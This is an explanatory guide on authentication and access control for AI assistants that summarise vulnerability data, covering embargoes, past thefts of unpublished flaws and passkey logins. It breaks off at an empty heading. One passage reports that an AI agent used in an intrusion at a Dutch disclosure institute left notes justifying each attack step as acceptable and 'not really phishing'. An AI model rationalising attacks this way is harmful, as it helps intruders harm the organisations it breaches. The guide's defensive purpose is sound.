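# Authentication, authorisation and access control for AI systems that hold vulnerability data

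## Vulnerability data, the AI assistants that read it, and the basic terms of access control

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's account or run their own commands on a company's server. Organisations keep records of these flaws so that they can fix them. Some now use vulnerability assistants, which are AI systems that search and summarise the records to answer questions. Many of the records are public, but others describe unfixed flaws and would help an intruder about as much as they help the people fixing them. Controlling access to a vulnerability assistant means deciding who may learn what from it and enforcing those decisions.

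### How a flaw becomes public

People who work on vulnerabilities refer to them by CVE number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a voluntary international programme that gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own identifier. This lets a software maker and a customer know they mean the same flaw. The programme authorises software makers, research groups, national response teams and others to assign the numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a CVE record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw where the assigner can determine it, describe the flaw in prose and point to at least one public reference. It should also list the versions that contain the fix, but it does not identify who still runs the old version.

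KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German trade site, cites a count of 97,664 of these records for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to look for flaws. No security team reads a hundred thousand records by hand, which is probably the most obvious reason to want an AI assistant.

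A flaw usually goes through coordinated vulnerability disclosure before it gets its public record. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures since 1988, describes this as gathering information from finders, sharing it among stakeholders, and then telling the public. The finder first reports the flaw privately to the software's maker or, for open-source software, to the volunteers who maintain it. Everyone involved then keeps the report private, under an embargo, while the maker confirms the flaw and prepares a fix. Other companies may have built the same code into their own products. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how the centre and the maker pass the fix to those companies privately, where they can, before publication. The maker or the coordinator then publishes an advisory, and the CVE record follows within 72 hours.

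A CVE number often exists before anyone publishes the vulnerability's details. *Vulnerability Status*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes numbers set aside in this way as "reserved". The database leaves out reserved records, so a number can appear in a company's internal tickets well before an outsider could look it up.

An embargo ends on a set date, whether or not a fix is available. CERT/CC's default is 45 days from its first attempt to contact the maker. Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, and Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that this period will drop to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, cuts the company's period from 90 days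 to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. Both organisations give much the same reason. If one AI model can find a flaw, someone else may well find it with another model, so an embargo keeps the flaw secret for less time than it used to. Silvanovich still sees some short-term benefit in secrecy, which is partly why Project Zero is shortening the period in steps. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, has gone further for lesser flaws. Since 26 October 2026, KIberblick reports, it has taken low- and medium-severity reports in public from the start.

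Even so, many flaws are under embargo at any one time. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software with AI, estimated that the company had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers by 22 May. The maintainers had patched 75 of them, and 65 of those had public advisories. Anthropic thought maintainers had quietly patched some others without its knowledge, and it was still early in the 90 days. But at that point a fairly small group of people knew about hundreds of serious flaws that most users of the software had never heard of.

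### Who may properly see which records

The CVE Program requires software makers that assign CVE numbers to publish their vulnerability information where anyone can read it without registering or logging in, so an assistant that hid a public advisory from an employee would protect nothing. Some details of a publicly known flaw may still be private. A maker may keep further detail behind its own access controls, and under its new policy Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch is available before it shares full technical details.

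Only the finder, the maintainers, any coordinator and the people they choose to bring in may read an embargoed report. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, written for maintainers, includes drawing up an embargo list among its steps. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, OpenAI's plan for handling flaws found by AI also leaves maintainers to decide who learns of them first. A chief executive who isn't on the list has no more right to read the report than any other employee who isn't on it. The restriction ends on the day of publication, at least for whatever the advisory contains.

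Exposure records differ in that they have no upcoming publication date. An exposure record shows which of an organisation's own machines have a given flaw and whether anyone has fixed it. The flaw itself may be public, but the fact that a particular server at a particular company still has it is sensitive. Some of these flaws have no public record, because the CVE Program advises against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, and against treating an administrator's well-documented change to a default setting as a vulnerability. A flaw in a company's in-house payroll program, for example, may be recorded only in that company's exposure records.

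Good security practice also makes these records more informative. A directive that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued to federal agencies in June 2026 sets deadlines for fixes based partly on whether outsiders can reach the affected system from the internet and whether an attacker could take full control of it. According to KIberblick's summary, the agency has three days in the worst case. Anyone who follows such a scheme has to record this information alongside the machine's name.

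### A running example

In this invented example, a company has a vulnerability assistant that holds 1,000 records: 900 public advisories, 80 exposure records and 20 embargoed reports. Four people use the assistant.

| User | Job | Records the job calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Developer on the payments team | The public advisories, and exposure records for the payments team's machines |
| Ben | Security analyst | The public advisories and all 80 exposure records |
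| Chen | Responder named on one embargoed report | The public advisories and that one report |
| Dana | Outside contractor | The public advisories, unless the company decides that a task needs more |

Two records will come up again. One is an exposure record showing that a payments server called pay-03 still has CVE-1900-0007, a public flaw with a fix available. The other is the embargoed report that names Chen. It carries the reserved number CVE-1900-0042 and concerns a software library that the payments servers use. (Both numbers are fictional and use the prefix "CVE-1900-", which the CVE Program sets aside for examples.) Ana works on those servers every day and would want to know about the second flaw, but is not on the embargo list.

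Companies already sell products of this kind. The security company runZero, whose platform inventories a customer's machines and their weaknesses, advertises natural-language search in version 5.1. The advertisement appears on the same page as todb's blog post *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (2026).

### One question, from login to answer

The invented assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages, from the raw sources to the delivered response. The first two take place before anyone asks a question. The company gathers its 1,000 records, and an indexing program cuts them into passages and computes an embedding for each. An embedding is a long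 list of numbers, computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

Now Ana logs in, which gives the system a name to attach to whatever follows, and types: "Which payments servers still need urgent fixes?" The search program computes an embedding for the question as well. Call it q, and call the embedding of any stored passage d. A common way to compare them is by the cosine of the angle between the two:

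cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. A score near 1 means the question and the passage are about much the same thing. The program keeps the highest-scoring passages, perhaps eight, and in many systems a second model then improves their order.

That formula doesn't depend on who is asking, so if Ana and Dana type the same words, they get the same eight passages unless another part of the system changes the results. The record for pay-03 will probably score well, and so will the embargoed report on CVE-1900-0042, because that report is about payments servers and an urgent flaw.

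The program then fills the context window, which is the text a language model uses to write an answer, with the company's standing instructions, the eight passages and Ana's question. The model writes an answer and the application displays it, perhaps with links to the records. The assistant's own account opened the records, rather than Ana's, and in the simplest set-up that account can read all 1,000.

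Xu and colleagues call content under this kind of restriction "protected knowledge". The system may use it to support an answer but must not reveal more of it than the organisation's policy permits. They count both outright release and reconstruction as disclosure. An answer to Ana could therefore break the embargo without quoting the report, for instance by advising the payments team to take a particular library out of service by Friday.

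In the basic RAG system, a fixed program runs one search and the model only writes the answer, whereas an agent's model can also request tools, such as a database query, a network scan or a form that opens a repair ticket. Surrounding software carries out each request and adds the result to the context window, and the model then produces either another request or a final answer. If Ana asks an agent to open a ticket for every unpatched payments server, it might query the exposure records, look up who maintains each machine and file six tickets, choosing each step based on the text returned by the previous one. An agent can also change things, while the basic assistant can only read. Someone must decide in advance, for each tool, whether Ana may trigger its use.

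### Authentication, authorisation and enforcement

Authentication means establishing that a person or program is who or what it claims to be. The company authenticates Ana when she logs in with a password and a code from a phone. Authorisation means deciding what an authenticated person or program may do. Ana may log in successfully and still not be authorised to read the record for pay-03. Access control is the wider term, and covers the rules and mechanisms that enforce authorisation decisions. *Access Controls*, a guide entry from the American research organisation RAND, places identification before both authentication and authorisation. The user first claims a name, then the system verifies the claim and grants or denies the request.

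Security engineers also distinguish the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, from the policy enforcement point, which enforces that decision. In the example, the enforcement point might sit in the search program. Before the program passes on a passage from the report on CVE-1900-0042, it sends the decision point a query containing the user (Ana), the action (read) and the record. The decision point checks the rules and returns "deny", so the program drops the passage.

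Decision and enforcement are worth distinguishing because they can fail separately. The rules may be wrong, say because someone entered Ana on the embargo list by mistake, and the enforcement point then lets the passage through. Or the rules may be correct, but some path to the data bypasses them. A nightly job that emails a digest of new records to the payments team would leak the report, even though the decision point would have refused access if the job had checked with it. RAND lists advice from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, to check permissions on every request and verify that the checks happen in the right place, which addresses this second kind of failure.

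The four users and 1,000 records in the example make 4,000 pairs, and each pair needs a yes or no for reading alone. The answer is always yes for the 3,600 pairs that involve public advisories. A mistake can matter in the other 400. Deciding those by hand would be tedious, especially since they would need revisiting whenever someone changes teams or an embargo ends. Companies therefore write general rules based on the user's role, on attributes of the user and the record, or on recorded relations between them.

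Whatever form the rules take, they are usually judged by least privilege, the principle that each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Dana would start with access to the 900 advisories and get more only when a task calls for it. OWASP's advice to deny access by default fits this principle, so nobody can read a new record until someone writes a rule that covers it. The assistant's own account has the widest permission in the example, access to all 1,000 records, which it did not need to answer Ana's question about payments servers.

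## Why an assistant that summarises vulnerabilities attracts attackers

In the running example, the assistant's own account can read 100 records that the public can't: 80 exposure records and 20 embargoed reports. The argument for treating the assistant as a high-value target is that attackers already steal unpublished vulnerability data, and have broken into organisations whose business is handling it. The amount of this data is also growing, because AI models find flaws faster than people fix them. An assistant reads and ranks the data for whoever is logged in, and even an incomplete answer helps an intruder who also has AI tools. The evidence for most of these claims is good, but it is weakest for the claim about the assistant itself, because the best-known thefts involved ordinary databases and file stores.

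### Thefts of unpublished flaws

F5 is an American company whose BIG-IP products sit between the internet and an organisation's servers, where they direct traffic and block some attacks. An attacker who breaks into BIG-IP may therefore be able to reach the network behind it. On 15 October 2025, F5 reported in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that an intruder working for a government had kept long-term access to some of its systems. F5 had learned of this on 9 August. The intruder had copied files from F5's BIG-IP development environment and from a platform where its engineers keep technical notes. Some of the files contained parts of the BIG-IP source code, and some described undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working on.

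F5 said it knew of no critical flaws among the undisclosed ones, and of no attacks that used any of the undisclosed flaws. It also said some files held configuration details for a small percentage of its customers, which is closer to what an exposure record contains. F5 released fixes alongside the announcement, and the same day CISA ordered federal agencies to install them, within a week for the main products. But F5 had detected the intrusion 67 days before the announcement, which it delayed with the US Justice Department's agreement. Throughout that time, the intruder could read about flaws that F5's customers did not know they had.

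The F5 case doesn't prove that the intruder was looking for information about flaws. Source code is also valuable, partly because someone who studies it patiently can find new flaws. An older case shows a clearer link between stolen records and an attack.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tracks its bugs in a database called Bugzilla. Most entries are public, but only certain users can open the ones about unfixed security flaws. In September 2015 Mozilla disclosed that someone had taken over one of those users' accounts. The user had reused the password on another website, and a breach there had revealed it. Mozilla confirmed access going back to September 2014, saw some signs of it a year earlier, and then counted what the intruder had read.

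| Restricted Bugzilla entries the intruder read | Number |
|---|---|
| Private for reasons other than a security flaw | 110 |
| Minor security problems | 22 |
| Severe flaws already fixed in a released version of Firefox | 43 |
| Severe flaws not yet fixed when the intruder read about them | 10 |
| Total | 185 |

Mozilla fixed two of the last ten flaws within a week of the intruder reading about them and another five within 36 days. The remaining three stayed open for 131, 157 and 335 days. Mozilla concluded that the intruder had used one of the ten to attack Firefox users before Mozilla released a fix on 6 August 2015. It had no evidence of attacks using the others. Afterwards, Mozilla made everyone with access to restricted entries change their password and use a second login step. It also began reducing the number of these users and limiting what each could do.

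### A break-in at a disclosure institute

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a good test of whether expertise in security protects organisations that specialise in vulnerabilities. Its volunteers scan the internet for vulnerable systems and warn the owners, so it collects something like exposure records for other people's machines. Its response team, DIVD CSIRT, counts 509,098 vulnerable internet addresses in its notifications for 2024 and 90,304 for 2025.

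In September 2026 an intruder broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD). Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, reported that the intruder combined two zero-days (flaws that attackers use before the maker has a fix) in Zammad, the institute's helpdesk software. The intruder gained full control of the helpdesk machine within seconds, then reached other services and copied data. DIVD attributes the speed to an AI agent. The attack scripts in its logs contain notes justifying each action as acceptable and not really phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords and the like), which a human attacker would have little reason to write.

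The published dates differ slightly. Muncaster reports that DIVD noticed suspicious activity on 24 September, the date of the institute's first blog post about the break-in. DIVD CSIRT lists the case as starting on 22 September. The institute publicly described the method on 30 September.

According to Muncaster's article of 2 October, the intruder got volunteers' data, including DIVD email addresses and possibly contact details. Someone could use these to impersonate the institute's staff. Nothing in the article suggests that the intruder took vulnerability records. The institute credits its network segmentation and its staff's response with stopping the intruder from going deeper. Marchive (2026) reported in *Artex* on 27 November that the institute had since shared more about the attack.

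The DIVD case suggests that people who find flaws for a living can still lose control of a machine in seconds, through flaws that nobody had told them about. An organisation with vulnerability data therefore has to plan for an intruder who is already inside. At DIVD, an internal barrier did much to limit the intrusion.

### More unfixed flaws on file

The most useful information stolen from Bugzilla concerned ten unfixed flaws. Collections of such information are now much larger. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software and publishes a running count of the results. The figures below are from 2 November 2026.

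| Anthropic's count, all severities | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without an independent check | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reported findings, 629 have been patched, which leaves 4,458, or about 88%, with no known patch. Some of these may not be unfixed flaws, because some of the 3,225 unchecked reports may be false alarms and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without telling Anthropic. But even if every unchecked report were false and all 629 patches fixed flaws from the reviewed group, there would still be 1,862 − 629 = 1,233 findings that outside experts had confirmed and for which Anthropic knew of no patch.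 The true number is probably a good deal higher, because 94% of the findings that the firms reviewed were real.

Anthropic has not yet reported some of its findings. The outside firms have confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 have gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were already known, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting to be reported because capacity is limited. The maintainers who would fix those flaws may not know about them. Until a finding's disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes only a digital fingerprint of the details, not the project's name.

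Fixes take time even for very serious flaws. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from Wiz Research, a security team that used AI models to help find a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind a great many websites. The team found the flaw on 19 August 2026 and confirmed within two days that it let a stranger run commands on servers that used WordPress or Drupal, two popular systems for building websites. It reported the flaw on 24 August. The PHP project acknowledged the report 28 days later, on 21 September, and released a fix on 21 October, 58 days after the report. Anyone who had stolen the report in those eight weeks would have known a way into websites that their owners could not yet patch.

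Some findings may stay dangerous for much longer. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected.

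The maker of a single flawed program can patch it, but here everyone who uses the affected cryptography has to move to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying and still expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems. Slower organisations will presumably take longer, and the findings will be worth stealing until they finish. The two companies have also tightened security around their most capable models. This makes sense if a model that found a weakness once could find it again, because an intruder with access to the model might then not need the written findings.

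### What a summary saves the intruder

By Mozilla's count, 110 of the 185 restricted entries the Bugzilla intruder accessed had nothing to do with security flaws, and most of the severe flaws already had fixes. To find the ten severe flaws that were still open, someone had to read through the technical discussions and compare them with the current version of Firefox.

A vulnerability assistant is built to do that kind of work. Suppose an intruder has Ben's login and asks, "Which of our internet-facing machines have an unfixed flaw that gives full control, and which should we fix first?" Ben might ask the same question in his routine work. Good exposure records include whether outsiders can reach each machine and what an attacker could do with it, so the assistant can pick a handful of the 80 and list the worst first. The intruder can use this repair list as a list of targets without changing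 it.

The assistant can also join records that the company keeps in different places. The embargoed report on CVE-1900-0042 concerns a software library and needn't mention the company. An inventory may show which payments servers use that library. Either record alone is of little use to a thief, but an assistant that can read both could list the servers open to an attack for which no fix exists yet.

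Mistakes in the answer matter less to an intruder than to Ben. Take five machines that the assistant lists as vulnerable, and suppose that each entry has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17,

while the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.998.

Ben needs the whole list to be right and would like to know about any missing machines, while an intruder usually needs only one way in. The 70% figure is invented, and real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one outdated data source could spoil the whole list. Even so, an assistant too unreliable for the security team to depend on could be useful to an intruder.

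How much the assistant adds to the danger depends on what else the intruder can do. Someone who has copied the whole database gains little from the assistant, because they can give the data to their own language model and ask the same questions in private. The assistant is more useful to someone who has stolen an ordinary employee's login and can't get at the database directly, especially if it can read more than its users can. A few sensible questions about urgent repairs are also less likely to look odd in a log than copying 1,000 records.

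This part of the argument is based more on how the systems work and on the Bugzilla counts than on any record of attacks. The intruders at F5 and Mozilla took files or opened database entries without using an assistant, although one would probably have helped the Mozilla intruder.

### How far a hint goes

Letting an assistant mention an embargoed flaw without the technical details is a less reasonable compromise than it used to be. In the past, an attacker who knew only that a library had a serious flaw still had a lot of skilled work to do, and often got nothing from it.

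Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer science professor who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, described in August 2026 how quickly a public security patch can now attract probes. OCaml developers had shared a patch for discussion, which ordinarily takes a few days, and a release within a week or two is reasonable. According to the excerpt that Willison (2026) published on 28 August, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes within about ten minutes, which suggested that automated programs were watching the public repositories.

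*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy describing how he used AI agents to find an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". An exploit is the code or series of steps that puts a flaw to use. Madhavapeddy could have been using this one well before the public patch, and he concluded that a rumour of a security problem now seems to be enough to find an exploit.

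The probes came after developers had shared the patch, which gives far more information than a rumour. Only Madhavapeddy's own trial used a rough description, and it involved a single expert who knows OCaml extremely well and knew there was something to find. An outsider with a vaguer hint might well have failed.

Still, the account fits what others have seen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. In November, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had found an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them. A patch gives attackers clues about the flaw it fixes, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows which lines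 changed. Attackers have long done this by hand. A tool that automates it could shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks, leaving users less time to install the fix.

Both kinds of restricted record become more sensitive as a result. For an embargoed report, the name of the library and the general type of flaw may now need nearly as much protection as the details. If the assistant advised Ana to take a particular library out of service by Friday, that advice alone might be enough for an attacker's AI agent to find the flaw. An exposure record becomes more valuable because it shows an attacker where to use an exploit. The fix for CVE-1900-0007 is public, so an attacker may be able to work out an exploit from it fairly easily, and the record for pay-03 would then identify a system to use it on.

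### Whether the data is secret in the first place

Most of this information is already public. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 records are advisories that anyone can read, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing them. Even the flaw on pay-03 has a public CVE number and a published fix.

The company has not disclosed that pay-03 still has the flaw, though. Outsiders can sometimes discover such flaws by scanning. DIVD's volunteers scan other people's systems, and in 2024 they sent warnings about half a million addresses. Criminals can scan too, so for an internet-facing machine, a stolen exposure record saves them some time and conspicuous traffic, but perhaps not much else.

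Scanning from outside doesn't reach a payments server on an internal network. An attacker would have to get inside and scan from there, where the company has a better chance of noticing. A scan for known flaws also wouldn't find the hole in an in-house payroll program, because there is no public description of it. The objection is a good reason not to restrict the 900 advisories, but it applies much less to internal machines, which may well hold the company's most valuable data.

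### Whether attackers still need to steal flaws

A more serious objection is that attackers with AI can find flaws themselves, so stolen collections are losing their value. There is quite a lot of evidence for this. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The companies expect AI to make sophisticated attack skills cheaper and more accessible, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Whoever broke into DIVD already had two zero-days. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Project Zero and Anthropic are both shortening their disclosure periods because they expect others to find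 the same flaws.

A stolen list of reviewed vulnerabilities saves an attacker less work than the size of the review backlog suggests. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits its reporting, and its outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 candidates. Their work has some value to an attacker because they also reproduce each flaw and judge its severity. But they failed to confirm only 367 of the candidates they reviewed, or about 6%, so an attacker who skipped the review and tried the candidates directly would waste little time on false alarms.

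Madhavapeddy's experience is better evidence that stolen reports keep some value. In that trial, the rough description seems to have helped the AI agents, presumably by narrowing their search. A rumour would add nothing if agents could find every flaw in a program without help. Embargoed reports are still valuable, but they will probably become less so as models improve and hints matter less.

Exposure records are different because, however good a model is at reading source code, it can't learn from a public library's code that pay-03 runs an old version of the library. An attacker has to get that information from the company or by probing its network. The information is arguably more valuable when exploits are easy to produce, because an attacker with thousands of exploits, rather than one to try wherever possible, has to know which of them will work on a given target. So if the objection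 is right about where AI is heading, a company should worry relatively more about its 80 exposure records and less about its 20 embargoed reports.

### What secrecy costs the defenders

Restrictions also slow down the people who fix things. Ana, for example, isn't allowed to know about CVE-1900-0042. During the 58 days before the PHP fix, site owners who knew of the flaw could have watched for attacks or switched off whatever they could do without. Waiting for access can also cause problems inside a company. If the worst flaws have a three-day deadline, as they do at US federal agencies, an engineer who waits two days for permission to see an exposure record has one day left to act on it.

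People who fix flaws are already in short supply. Maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported by November. Hindering attackers by making maintainers' work harder could easily do more harm than good. Willison takes Madhavapeddy's account to mean that existing embargo practices in open source may no longer work, and the curl project has already stopped handling its less severe reports privately.

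Much of this delay, though, comes from restrictions that are too crude. Ana needs the exposure records for the payments team's machines and can have them without seeing anyone else's. Ben needs all 80 for his job. A rule that lets both of them work and keeps Dana out slows nobody down, provided the company keeps it up to date.

The embargoed report is the harder case, because Ana needs it but still shouldn't see it. Telling her alone would probably do no harm, but every company that uses the library has someone in her position, and a warning to all of them would soon reach people who would attack the servers. If a rumour is enough to find an exploit, a wide warning before there is a fix is riskier than it was a few years ago. Embargoes still seem worth keeping for severe flaws, as long as they are short.

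### Which logins are worth stealing

A vulnerability assistant's value as a target depends on what it can read. One that held only the 900 public advisories would be about as useful to an attacker as a search engine. In the example, if permissions match each person's job, Dana's login gives an intruder only public information, Chen's also gives access to one embargoed report, and Ben's to all 80 exposure records. The assistant's own account gives access to all 100 restricted records at once.

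A database administrator's account might give an attacker just as much, and companies have had to protect those accounts for decades. But a database may have only two or three administrators, while an assistant is meant for developers, analysts and contractors who log in every day from laptops and phones. Someone can steal any of their logins, and getting an answer takes no technical skill because users ask questions in plain English. Mozilla lost its 185 entries through one user who had reused a password.

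## Authentication: establishing who is asking

Ben may read all 80 exposure records and Dana may read none, so the vulnerability assistant has to establish which of them is asking. Entering Ben's username is only a claim to be Ben, and authentication has to test that claim before the system looks up what Ben may read.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US government's standard for logins, describes authentication as establishing that someone controls the secrets attached to an account. A successful login is therefore reasonable evidence that the visitor is the person who used the account last time, but little evidence of who that person is. If the company had set up Chen's account for an impostor, every later login by the impostor would succeed. Checking who is behind a new account is a separate step called identity proofing. It matters for embargoed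 reports because the maintainers agreed to share theirs with Chen, and the company has to attach that name to the right account.

### Passwords, codes and passkeys

A user sends the same password at every login, so anyone who sees it once can use it again. A one-time code from a phone app would probably have stopped the Bugzilla intruder, who used a password leaked from another website, since each code works only once and that website didn't have them. Guessing a code is also hard. Temoshok and colleagues allow at most 100 failed attempts in a row, and 100 guesses at a six-digit code succeed with a probability of about

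100 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000.

Codes don't protect against phishing, though. Suppose Ben follows an email link to a copy of the assistant's login page. He types his password and code, and the fake site passes both to the real one before the code expires. The real site can't detect the relay, so it logs the attacker in as Ben. Temoshok and colleagues therefore don't count any method as phishing-resistant if the user types in a code, because nothing ties the code to one connection. Their definition requires protection that doesn't depend on the user's vigilance. That seems right for a company whose developers and contractors log in every day, since one of them will eventually click on the wrong link.

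Passkeys meet this definition. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays with the user, on a phone, laptop or USB security key, and makes digital signatures. The site keeps the public key, which can check those signatures but can't make them, so someone who copied the site's whole database still couldn't log in as Ben. Passkeys are based on the WebAuthn standard, whose third version, *Web Authentication* (2026), became an official recommendation of the W3C, the web's main standards body, in August.

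### A passkey login, step by step

Ben has already registered a passkey, so the assistant's server has the public key on file. A login then goes like this:

1. Ben opens the login page, and the server sends the browser a challenge, which is a fresh string of random bytes (32 of them in W3C's sample code).
2. The browser writes a short record, c, containing the challenge and the address of the site that sent it. It computes a hash of c, which is a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if anything in c changes.
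3. The authenticator, meaning the device or program that holds the private key, finds the passkey for that site and asks Ben to approve the login with a fingerprint, a PIN or the press of a button.
4. The authenticator makes a signature, s = Sign(k, a ‖ H(c)). Here k is the private key, a is data from the authenticator that includes a hash of the site's domain name, H(c) is the hash of c, and ‖ means that one follows the other.
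5. The server checks the signature with Ben's public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the site names are its own.

If the fake site sits between Ben and the real server, it can fetch a genuine challenge from the server and pass it to Ben's browser. But the browser is connected to the fake site's address and blocks that site from using a passkey that belongs to another, so the attack normally ends without a signature. W3C makes the browser and the authenticator jointly responsible for this limit. A guide from WorkOS, which sells login software, explains that the authenticator ties each key to one site when it creates the key and won't use it for any other.

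If the authenticator signed anyway, the signed record would contain the fake site's address, so the real server would reject it. The attacker can't correct the address, because that would change H(c) and invalidate the signature. The attacker can't reuse the response later either, because the next login has a different challenge.

All this assumes that Ben's browser follows the rules, which it may not if there is malicious software on the laptop. A more ordinary weakness is the backup login. If the real site still accepts a password and a code, the fake site can show a message that passkeys are unavailable and ask Ben for those instead. Temoshok and colleagues call account recovery the weak point of many login systems. An attacker can avoid phishing altogether by persuading the helpdesk to register a new passkey for Ben's account.

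### How strong a login each record needs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) released the current edition of its identity guidelines, SP 800-63 Revision 4, in July 2025. The guidelines set three authentication assurance levels (AALs).

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof at login | One factor, such as a password | Two factors, such as a password and a code | Two factors, including a private key that can't leave its device |
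| Phishing-resistant method | Optional | The site must offer one | Required |
| Longest session before a new login | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |
| Longest idle time | No limit required | 1 hour (recommended) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

AAL1 is enough for the 900 public advisories. Even these need a login because users' questions about them can be sensitive. Someone who saw six questions about CVE-1900-0007 in Ana's history could guess which flaw the payments team still has.

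Exposure records need AAL2, and the company should make the phishing-resistant method compulsory, not optional. Temoshok and colleagues already require this of US federal agencies, for contractors and partners as well as staff. AAL3 would be safer still, and there is a good case for requiring it of Ben, whose login opens all 80 records. For Ana, the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits. She consults a few records on and off all day while patching servers, and would have to log in again in full whenever she had been idle for 15 minutes. Temoshok and colleagues warn that asking for credentials too often leads people to find workarounds.

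AAL3 suits the embargoed reports because few people open them, and not often. It rules out passkeys that synchronise between a person's devices, so Chen would need something like a USB security key. The company's copy of a report is more dangerous than the maintainers' copy because it sits next to an inventory of the servers that use the library. AAL3 is therefore still useful, even though the maintainers who wrote the report may be volunteers who keep their copy in an ordinary email account that the company can't protect.

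### After the login

Asking Ben for a security key before every question would make the assistant too tedious to use, so the server issues a session token once he has logged in. The token is a long random string that his browser sends back with each request, usually in a cookie. Temoshok and colleagues require at least 64 random bits, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. That makes guessing a token impractical, but an attacker can still steal one.

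Most session tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. If Ben logs in with a passkey at 09:00 and malware copies the token from his laptop at 09:20, an intruder in another country can use it at 09:21 to ask the assistant for Ben's repair list. The server checked the passkey at 09:00 and does not request it again, so the passkey protects against this attack no better than a weaker login would.

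Short sessions offer limited protection here. Under the recommended AAL2 limit, the stolen token could work until 09:00 the next day, and under AAL3 until 21:00 the same day. The idle limit may not help at all, since any activity resets it, including the intruder's. Even the AAL3 limit leaves the intruder plenty of time to ask one question about urgent repairs. Short sessions are more useful against a thief who finds an old token in a backup, or who buys a batch of tokens a week after they were stolen.

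Binding the token to a device addresses the theft more directly. Temoshok and colleagues point to an emerging standard called device-bound session credentials, which requires the browser to prove that it holds a secret key instead of just sending a string. If the device keeps that key in protected hardware, a copied cookie soon stops working anywhere else. An intruder who controls Ben's laptop can still send questions from it, but has to stay connected to do so, which gives the company some chance of noticing.

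The company can also require a fresh login before the assistant opens its most sensitive records, which security engineers call step-up authentication. The intruder has Ben's token but not his passkey, and so can't complete this login. After the fresh login, the server should issue a new token and give the extra access only to that one. If it upgraded the old token instead, the stolen copy would gain the same access as soon as Ben passed the check.

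For embargoed reports, the system has to check permission before it asks for a fresh, stronger login. Suppose Ana, who isn't allowed to read the report on CVE-1900-0042, asks a question about payments servers that matches it. If the assistant asked her to log in again before opening the report, the request would reveal that there was something secret about payments servers. When the permission check comes first, Chen, who is allowed to read the report, sees the login prompt, and Ana sees an answer written from the other records.

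### A flaw that let strangers skip the login

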